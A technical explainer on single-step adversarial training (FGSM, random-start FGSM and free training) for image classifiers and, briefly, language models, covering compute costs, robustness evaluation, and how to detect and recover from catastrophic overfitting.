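# Single-step adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers and language models

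## What adversarial training does and why one gradient step is tempting

Adversarial training makes a neural network resistant to inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Before each update of the network's weights, the training program searches for small changes to the training inputs that make the network's answers worse. It then trains the network on the altered inputs, paired with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the mid-2010s and later applied it to language models. Its main drawback is that the search usually takes several times as much computation as the weight update. Single-step (or fast) adversarial training reduces the search to one gradient computation. This makes the method practical, but the network can abruptly lose its robustness during training, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

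### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave the photograph.

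They explained this fragility as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts each input by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Most research on fast adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so shifting each by 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps) can move the score by about 96 times the average weight size.

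Random noise of the same size does far less damage because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. Training on it also gives little protection. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, and a network trained with random noise on every pixel still misclassified 86.2%. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%.

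So the network has to practise on the worst perturbations, not on typical ones. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, wrote this down as a min-max problem. The version that later work usually cites comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

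Here θ is the network's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. 𝔼 is the average over D, the distribution the examples come from. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the input. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel, and the perturbation budget ε caps it. In most image experiments, ε is 8/255. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

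The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximization, the search for the most damaging allowed perturbation. Each image needs its own search because each has its own worst case. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size because it is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. A good approximation is still very useful, because if the loss is small at its maximum, it is small everywhere within the budget, and no allowed perturbation will fool the network.

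The outer minimization is ordinary training on x + δ instead of x. The program finds a damaging δ, holds it fixed, and takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss at x + δ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ is a true maximizer. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, because the loss has kinks and δ is only approximate. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial loss fell steadily, but they used a strong search for δ. With a weak search, the update may lower the loss at a point that isn't the most damaging one, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

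### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest way to approximate the inner maximum is to pretend that the loss is linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Near x,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Only the sum depends on δ. The per-pixel budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others, so each term can be maximized alone. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε; if it is negative, −ε. Hence

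$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g),$$

and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced.

A different budget gives a different formula. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the pixels have to share the budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the sum of gᵢδᵢ is at most the length of g times the length of δ, with equality when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

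$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Huang and colleagues list both solutions and a third, for a budget on the sum of absolute changes, that puts the entire change into the most sensitive pixel.

For a toy input with three pixels and gradient (0.5, −0.02, 0.1), FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount, (+ε, −ε, +ε), although the loss hardly depends on the second pixel. The Euclidean step is roughly ε × (0.98, −0.04, 0.20), so nearly all of the change is to the first pixel.

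Both formulas are exact only for the linear approximation. For logistic regression, FGSM still finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget for every image, because the loss rises or falls with a single weighted sum of the pixels. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

For a deep network, FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst-case perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion state this condition and caution that the error of the linear approximation grows with the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation. FGSM always moves to a corner of the allowed box, and the corners are the points farthest from x.

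Real networks can come close to the condition. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 and found that, while the network stayed robust, a much more thorough attack never raised the average loss more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Mądry and colleagues judged FGSM a reasonable attack to train against when ε is small, but found that networks trained with it at larger ε had no robustness to stronger attacks. Near-linearity therefore depends on both the weights and ε, and training changes the weights at every update.

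### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops the assumption that one gradient describes the whole allowed region. It takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big[\,\delta_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)\big].$$

The projection Π returns any perturbation that has left the allowed region to its edge. For the per-pixel budget this just means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. PGD-K is the version with K steps, usually from a random starting point. (The name is a slight misnomer, since the attacker climbs the loss.)

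FGSM and PGD behave differently when the loss curves. Suppose the loss rises as one pixel changes by up to 3/255, then falls. FGSM computes the slope at zero and moves the pixel by 8/255, well past the peak, where the loss may be lower than at the start. PGD, starting from zero with steps of 2/255, moves to 2/255 and then to 4/255, where the slope has reversed, so it steps back and forth across the peak.

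There is no proof that PGD finds the true maximum of such a bumpy function, only experimental evidence. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, and this seven-step version, PGD-7, has been a common reference point since.

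### Counting the cost

Training compute can be measured in pairs of passes through the network, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute a gradient. Ordinary training uses one pair per weight update. PGD-K uses K pairs to build the perturbation and one more to update the weights, or K + 1 in all. FGSM training is the case K = 1, so it uses two. PGD-7 therefore takes eight times as much compute per update as ordinary training and four times as much as FGSM.

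Measured times fit this count closely. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed one epoch (a full run through the training images) on CIFAR-10 at 25.36 seconds with a single-step attack and 104.94 seconds with PGD-7. An epoch of "free" training, which uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights and so needs only one forward and backward pass per update, took 13.08 seconds. The times for free, single-step and PGD-7 training are very close to a 1 : 2 : 8 ratio.

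Saving a minute or so per epoch adds up, although it hardly matters on small images. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran more than twenty methods for 100 epochs each under identical settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, FGSM training took about two and a quarter hours and PGD training took almost eight.

### Measuring robustness

Whether single-step training produces as good a network as multi-step training depends on the attack used to test it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each of the three scores under attack is an upper bound on the network's real robustness, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

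Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead an attack, making the network look robust when it isn't. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as the local gradient not usefully pointing towards the nearest adversarial examples. Even multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant can cause it. The classifier's decisions stay the same, but the computed gradient can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in.

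That example comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack partly to catch such cases. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard robustness test for image classifiers: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, nearly all were less robust than their papers had reported.

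Single-step training still looks efficient under this stricter test. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured 37.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for plain FGSM training and 44.33% for PGD training. The best multi-step run reached 50.49% in about 7,000 seconds, while a refined single-step method reached 49.99% in about 2,600. However, the benchmark scores every method on the version of the network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so a plain FGSM run that lost its robustness halfway through training would still be scored on a version from before the loss.

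### Tokens, embeddings and hidden activations

The same method applies to language models if the perturbation is added to continuous vectors. Tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, are discrete, so an attack cannot shift one by a small ε. An embedding attack instead perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A latent attack perturbs the hidden activations at a chosen layer, which are the vectors that the layer computes and passes to the next. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a named attack, which should be low, whereas robust accuracy should be high.

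Perturbing a network's hidden activations is an old idea. Huang and colleagues proposed splitting an image classifier into lower and upper layers and applying the worst-case step to the vector that passes between them. Pixels have a fixed range, but many networks place no upper limit on their hidden activations. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when such networks were trained this way, their activations became very large, which made a perturbation of fixed size tiny by comparison. This weakened the attack without making the network more robust.

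### When the attack stops being an attack

Single-step training on images carries a similar danger, because the training loss is measured only at the perturbed points that the program's own search returns. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that with FGSM as the search, a sufficiently flexible network can drive this loss towards zero in two ways. Either no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or harmful perturbations exist but the loss has become so curved around the training images that a single gradient no longer leads to them. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured loss and robustness along straight paths from a robust average of the weights to the weights after a collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness to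 a ten-step PGD attack, so the training loss alone would have given no reason to stop the run.

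## Three ways to train cheaply: plain FGSM, a random start, and free training

Small details of the training loop decide whether low-compute adversarial training works. Two programs can both take one gradient step per weight update and train for 30 epochs, yet one ends with 46% robust accuracy and the other with 0%, only because one takes a longer step.

### Plain FGSM training

The program works through the training set in minibatches, small groups of images (often 128) that share one weight update. For each minibatch:

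1. Load the images x and their labels y.
2. Run x through the network, compute the loss, and backpropagate to the pixels to get the gradient g.
3. Set δ = ε sign(g), and clip x + δ to the valid range of pixel values.
4. Holding δ fixed, run x + δ through the network and backpropagate the loss to the weights.
5. Take one optimizer step on the weights.

Holding δ fixed in step 4 doesn't change the gradient with respect to the weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent doesn't account for how the attack will change when the weights do.

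Their own version of 2014 trained on clean and altered images in equal parts:

$$\tfrac12\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The clean half adds almost no computation, because the backward pass in step 2 can also supply its weight gradient. The min-max objective has no clean term, and neither do the later recipes.

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits as well as robustness. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM training lowered the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. When they widened the layers from 240 units to 1,600, the error averaged 0.78% with adversarial training and was 1.14% without it. Their evidence of robustness was weaker because they measured it with FGSM, the attack they had trained on, and a network can resist FGSM even after catastrophic overfitting.

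Plain FGSM training uses one attack step where PGD training uses several, but it is unreliable at larger perturbation budgets. When Wong and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the network reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD attack.

This weakness may not matter at small budgets, where plain FGSM may be enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 at each budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds per setting. Plain FGSM did almost as well as ten-step PGD up to 6/255. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it did so only up to 4/255. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets used in earlier work on fast training.

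### A random start

Wong and colleagues began from a puzzle. Free training, the third method in this section, also takes FGSM-style steps, yet it withstood PGD. One difference is that free training starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous minibatch. Since that perturbation was built for other images, there was little reason to think it a good starting point, and they guessed that any non-zero start would do. Their recipe of 2020 uses noise:

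1. Load the images x and their labels y.
2. Draw each entry of δ independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
4. Replace δ with δ + α sign(g), where α = 1.25ε (10/255 when ε is 8/255).
5. Clip δ to the range from −ε to ε, and x + δ to the valid pixel range.
6. Update the weights on x + δ, as in plain FGSM training.

Drawing the noise costs next to nothing, so the method still needs two forward–backward pairs per update.

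The step size α controls how many pixels end up at the edge of the budget. If the gradient at a pixel is positive, the pixel reaches +ε whenever its random start lies above ε − α, which happens with probability α/(2ε). With α = ε, half of the pixels reach the edge. With α = 1.25ε, 62.5% do, and the others end between 0.25ε and ε in the direction of the gradient. With α = 2ε, every pixel reaches the edge, so the perturbation is a corner of the box, as in plain FGSM.

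Wong and colleagues compared these choices on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaging over three seeds. They tested each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points. The bottom two rows show their own runs of free and PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups.

| Training attack | Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | **0.00%** | 12.37 |
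| FGSM | previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM | uniform noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM | uniform noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM | uniform noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | **0.00%** | 12.06 |
| Free, m = 8 | previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failures, since the run with the highest clean accuracy is one of the two that collapsed. The recommended step size is also close to the size at which training fails. In a sweep from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose until 10/255 and fell to zero for steps longer than 11/255. Stopping a failing run early can save part of its robustness.

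Tramèr and colleagues had already published a recipe with a random start in 2017, in which each pixel starts at +ε/2 or −ε/2 and then moves by ε/2. Wong and colleagues compared it with their own on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Over ten seeds, the older recipe averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the result depended heavily on the seed. Doubling the step alone didn't help (26.53%). Starting from uniform noise instead, with the original step, raised the average to 72.92%, and both changes together gave 86.21% with a standard deviation of only 0.75 points.

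Researchers disagree about why the noise helps. Wong and colleagues thought the network needs to be trained on perturbations from the whole allowed region, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit to the shorter average perturbation.

### How much of the speed comes from the single step

The best-known claim of the 2020 paper is a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, where PGD training had taken about 80 hours. Much of this gain came from two techniques that Wong and colleagues took from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training:

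- **A cyclic learning rate** rises in a straight line from zero to a maximum over the first half of the run, then falls back to zero. They chose the largest maximum at which the training loss didn't diverge, 0.2 for FGSM and PGD. With this schedule, networks can train in tens of epochs instead of hundreds.
- **Mixed-precision arithmetic** does much of the calculation with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which saves memory and, on suitable graphics cards, time.

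The rest of their settings were conventional: stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ and minibatches of 128.

They also applied the same techniques to PGD-7, which separates the effect of the techniques from that of the single step. On their hardware, the original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes. With the fast techniques and a different network, PGD-7 reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.49 minutes, a 284-fold reduction. Replacing PGD-7 with random-start FGSM cut the time to 6.34 minutes, a further factor of 2.8, which is useful but a small part of the total speedup.

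Their claim that random-start FGSM is as effective as PGD training also needs qualifying. Its robust accuracy of 46.06% matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD-7. But PGD-7 with the fast techniques and a longer run reached 50.69%, so using a single step lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

Good evidence that the robustness was real comes from two small MNIST networks, which Wong and colleagues tested with mixed-integer linear programming. This method can prove that no allowed perturbation changes a prediction. At ε = 0.1, they verified 96.8% of test images for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training. They could not do the same for CIFAR-10 because the computation grows too large.

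On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, random-start FGSM reached 43.43% robust accuracy in 12.14 hours on four graphics cards, while free training with m = 4 reached 43.28% in 52.20 hours. At ε = 4/255, FGSM reached 30.18% and free training 31.08%. Free training had higher clean accuracy at both settings, by 3.5 and 5 points. The time comparison favors FGSM because only the FGSM runs used mixed precision and smaller images early in training. Mixed precision alone would have shortened the free-training run to 38.76 hours.

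### Where the random start stops working

A random start lets FGSM training work at larger perturbation budgets, but only up to a limit. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random-start run collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the usual pattern. They did not repeat that experiment over several seeds, so the result may have been chance.

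Some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs also make failure more likely, as Wong and colleagues warned. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained for 200 epochs with a learning rate that dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and found that random-start FGSM still collapsed when ε or the step size was large. A short run with a cyclic schedule may be stable partly because it ends early, with a learning rate near zero.

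Even at 8/255, the recipe is not safe for every network. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) reran it with the recommended step size of 10/255. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, the network Wong and colleagues had used, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 47.16%. With the closely related ResNet-18, it averaged 15.95% with a standard deviation of 22 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others didn't. With the larger WideResNet-28, it was 0.06%. On CIFAR-100, it was zero with all three networks. The 2020 recipe is best read as a setting that works for one network and dataset and should be retested if either changes.

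### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) eliminated the separate attack computation in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Backpropagating the loss to the weights already does nearly all the work needed to compute the gradient with respect to the input pixels, so extending the same backward pass to the input yields both gradients with little more computation than one requires.

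The catch is that one backward pass gives only one attack step, and the weight update has by then already used the old perturbation. The method therefore trains on each minibatch m times in a row:

1. Choose the number of epochs N that ordinary training would need, and plan N/m sweeps through the training set. Set δ = 0 once, at the very start.
2. Load the images x and their labels y, keeping δ from the previous minibatch.
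3. Run x + δ through the network, and in one backward pass compute the gradient for the weights and the gradient g for the input.
4. Take one optimizer step on the weights.
5. Replace δ with δ + ε sign(g), and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the minibatch has had m updates, then return to step 2.

Because the number of sweeps shrinks by the factor m, the total number of weight updates stays the same as in ordinary training.

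### A worked count of the passes

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In minibatches of 128, one sweep takes 391 minibatches. The table counts forward–backward pairs.

| Method | Pairs per image in one sweep | Pairs for 50,000 images | Weight updates in one sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 550,000 | 391 |
| FGSM, with or without a random start | 1 + 1 = 2 | 100,000 | 391 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8 | 400,000 | 3,128 |

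A sweep of free training takes a lot of computation, but it also makes eight times as many weight updates, so papers usually count it as eight epochs. Each epoch then takes 50,000 forward-backward pairs, the same as ordinary training and half as many as FGSM.

The compute for a whole run also depends on how many epochs it needs. To reach 45% robust accuracy with the fast techniques, Wong and colleagues needed 15 epochs of FGSM, 80 epochs of free training (ten sweeps) or 10 epochs of PGD-7. That makes 1.5 million forward-backward pairs for FGSM and 4 million for each of the others. Training took 6.34 minutes with FGSM, 17.44 with free training and 17.49 with PGD-7, which is nearly the same ratio. Free training used the least compute per update but took about as long as PGD-7 overall, largely because it gained less from the cyclic learning rate.

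*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also objects to the name "free" because the replays often require many more training steps. It lists free training with m = 8 as requiring about 2.1 times as much computation as standard training.

### What free training achieved, and what m does

In 2019 the relevant comparison for free training was with PGD training, which was much slower. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Ordinary training took 780 minutes, free training with m = 8 took 785, and PGD-7 took 5,418. Under 20-step PGD, the free network kept 46.82% accuracy and the PGD-7 network 45.84%. On CIFAR-100, free training reached 25.88% and PGD-7 reached 22.76%.

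Raising m increases robustness at the expense of clean accuracy, up to a point. On CIFAR-10, raising m from 2 to 4 to 8 lifted robust accuracy from 33.92% to 41.15% to 46.82%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.45% to 85.96%. At m = 10, both scores were lower than at m = 8. Using few replays limits the attack to a few steps per image, but using many keeps the network on the same 128 images for a long time and reduces the number of sweeps through the whole set. When Shafahi and colleagues tested the second effect separately by replaying unaltered images, small values of m did little harm to clean accuracy, but large ones reduced it sharply.

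The best m was lower on ImageNet. At ε = 2/255, m = 4 gave 43.40% accuracy under 100-step PGD and m = 8 gave 40.00%. Each run took under 50 hours on one workstation with four graphics cards. Earlier groups had used 53 and 128 cards to train against 10-step and 30-step attacks, respectively, which took about 11 and 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. At ε = 4/255, training with two-step PGD took about 3.5 times as long as free training with m = 4, but reached 36.32% accuracy compared with 31.82%.

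Free training also needs its own schedule. Wong and colleagues had to lower its maximum learning rate from 0.2 to 0.04. When they used their fast ImageNet schedule for free training with m = 3 at ε = 4/255, it reached 22.18%. Doubling the epochs to match the compute of the FGSM run raised this to 27.08%, still three points behind FGSM. They had not tuned the schedule for free training, so a better result may be possible.

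Researchers still use the method as a substitute for PGD training that takes less compute, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). A variant called FreeLB adapts it to language models.

### Between one step and many

Free training computes one input gradient per weight update, so in terms of compute it belongs with the single-step methods. But it builds up the perturbation on each image over up to m steps, each with a fresh gradient, which is closer to PGD with a step size of ε. In recent papers, Teymourian and colleagues call it single-step with replay, while Pan and Yao list it as an approximation to multi-step training.

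Free training also differs from PGD in ways that weaken the attack. The weights change between steps, so each gradient is one update out of date by the time the network trains on the result. The first of the m updates on each minibatch uses a perturbation built for other images. The steps are also coarse. Because δ starts at zero and moves by ε each time, each entry can only be −ε, 0 or ε, apart from any clipping to the pixel range, and needs two replays to move from −ε to ε. This coarseness counts against the idea that plain FGSM fails because it never shows the network intermediate perturbations, since free training hardly does so either.

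At the usual budget of 8/255, the extra steps in free training do seem to protect it from catastrophic overfitting. In the 2026 reruns, free training with m = 8 stayed robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with every network tested, including those on which random-start FGSM's robust accuracy fell to zero. With WideResNet-28, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 48.30% on CIFAR-10 and 25.35% on CIFAR-100. Pan and Yao also found that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied far less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points under AutoAttack, compared with 5.33 for random-start FGSM.

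Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that free training and two-step PGD can also collapse, though at higher values of ε than plain FGSM. They ran free training for 96 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for the other methods, because it needed the extra epochs to get comparable results. On SVHN, at ε of 10/255 and above, free training failed differently, with the network converging to the same label for every image. No attack can change a constant prediction, so PGD accuracy equals clean accuracy, and the failure is visible only in the low clean accuracy.

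## Watching a run for collapse and rescuing it

A training program usually logs the training loss, the accuracy on perturbed training images and the accuracy on clean validation images. During catastrophic overfitting, all three hold roughly steady or improve. The failure shows only if the program also tests the network with an attack stronger than the single-step attack used in training.

### Defining a collapse

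*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* defines the failure with two attacks, a weak one for training and a stronger one for testing. Accuracy suddenly rises under the weak attack and suddenly falls under the stronger one, on training and test images alike. Pan replaces "suddenly" with numbers that anyone can check against a log of validation accuracy:

- accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch;
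- it stays below 10% for the following three epochs;
- accuracy under FGSM stays above 30% throughout.

Requiring a 30-point drop rules out a gradual decline, and waiting three epochs rules out a brief dip. The FGSM condition rules out a network that has stopped working, such as one that gives every image the same label.

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, tested a random-start FGSM run every ten batches over its last five epochs and found that its PGD accuracy plunged and then recovered within a few batches. The once-per-epoch log looked smooth, and the run finished with a robust network.

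Pan's thresholds suit CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and need adjusting elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, the highest PGD-10 accuracy in the benchmark by Pan and Yao was 32.64%, so a 30-point drop is barely possible. A collapsed network can also score slightly above 10%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the single-step method FGSM-MEP at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. The final network kept 11.40% accuracy under PGD-10, but only 3.74% under 50 PGD steps and 0.08% under AutoAttack. Anyone applying the 10% rule to PGD-10 alone would have missed this collapse.

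### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Robust accuracy can also decline slowly, even in multi-step training. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). In their PGD run on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by epoch 200. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, continued training lowered robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. Meanwhile, the loss on perturbed training images kept falling.

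In robust overfitting, the network has fitted the training images too closely, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it has fitted the training attack. Rice and colleagues explain that the two can be told apart by running a stronger attack on the training images. If the network fails on those as well as on the test images, the run has collapsed. In robust overfitting, it still does well on the training images under this attack, and its performance declines only on the test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes the two by how quickly performance declines, but a log with few checkpoints can make a gradual decline look sudden.

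A run that avoids collapse can still lose robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for up to 200 epochs, the usual step size of 10/255 eventually led to a collapse. A step size of 7/255 prevented it, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

Early stopping works well against robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. It had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the whole run. Early stopping recovers much less after a catastrophic collapse, because the collapse often comes before the network has finished learning.

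### One collapse, batch by batch

Pan retrained plain FGSM, the method most prone to collapse, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a ResNet-18 and the benchmark's protocol. Runs with three random seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In one of them, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch.

An epoch in this setup is about 383 batches, so Pan repeated the run with more frequent checkpoints. The steep part of the fall took only 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. At each checkpoint Pan saved the raw weights w and also their exponential moving average w̄, which the program updates after every batch:

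$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w .$$

Many training programs already keep such an average because it often performs better than the raw weights. The average responds slowly to a change in w. The new weights make up only 5% of it after 100 batches, and half only after almost 1,400.

The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one, 100 batches later. The cosine measures how closely the training attack's direction matches PGD-10's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

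| Measurement | Raw weights before | Raw weights after | Averaged weights, whole event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine with PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

The rise in clean accuracy is a symptom of the failure. Once the single-step attack no longer fools the model, the model is in effect training on clean images, so its clean accuracy improves as it would in ordinary training.

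Batch normalization layers rescale activations using stored statistics. Anyone repeating the comparison needs to recompute these statistics for the averaged network, because the stored values don't fit the averaged weights. Pan did this on 4,096 training images before each test. Without this step, the averaged network performed no better than chance.

Some images lost robustness earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images with the same attack starting points at every checkpoint, and counted an image as lost once the attack succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. Of the images the network classified robustly at the start, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image. On most of these, the correct class had started with only a narrow lead. A second, independently trained network lost images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). However, tracking the narrow-lead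 images separately did not give an earlier warning than tracking the average.

The averaged weights often keep working long after the raw weights collapse. Pan found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's published logs. In four of them, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the raw weights, and in the other seven it did not collapse within the 100 epochs. But on CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs with usable logs, 1 to 29 epochs after the raw weights.

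### Why the training loss doesn't pull the weights back

To see what separates the robust average from the collapsed weights, Pan tested networks along the straight line between them:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The network has the averaged weights at α = 0 and the raw weights at α = 1. Pan interpolated between them for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point on each line. The training loss stayed nearly level (within 7.5%) on all twelve lines. The 69–77% loss of robustness mentioned earlier occurred on the six lines that ended in collapsed weights, with the sharp fall starting at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

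The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the average, so the optimizer had not found a better solution by its own measure. It had moved sideways. Gradient descent changes the weights along a direction v in proportion to the slope of the loss in that direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\langle \Delta w, v\rangle = -\eta\,\langle \nabla L, v\rangle ,$$

where η is the learning rate. If the loss is nearly flat along v, this is close to zero, and training neither causes the drift on purpose nor reverses it. The flatness is specific to the loss under the single-step attack. Under PGD the loss would presumably rise steeply along the same line, but the training program never computes it.

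Pan's explanation of why the average stays robust is less convincing. Pan treats the drift as random noise that averaging cancels, but this works only when successive values are largely independent, and each set of weights starts from the previous one. If the raw weights followed a random walk, a plain average of them would wander too, with about a third of the variance. Pan describes the mathematical argument as informal, and the measured robustness of the average is much better evidence.

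### What to log

Pan found a short-lived warning sign. The cosine between the training attack and PGD declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. That is less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss the decline. Statistics computed from once-per-epoch logs, such as rising variance, gave a warning in only 3 of the 11 collapsed benchmark runs. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not a reliable sign either, since healthy runs sometimes had gaps of 15 points.

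Checking the cosine on one training batch in every 50 would add about ten forward–backward pairs to the 100 that FGSM training uses over those batches. This is about a tenth more compute, and it could give several readings inside the warning window.

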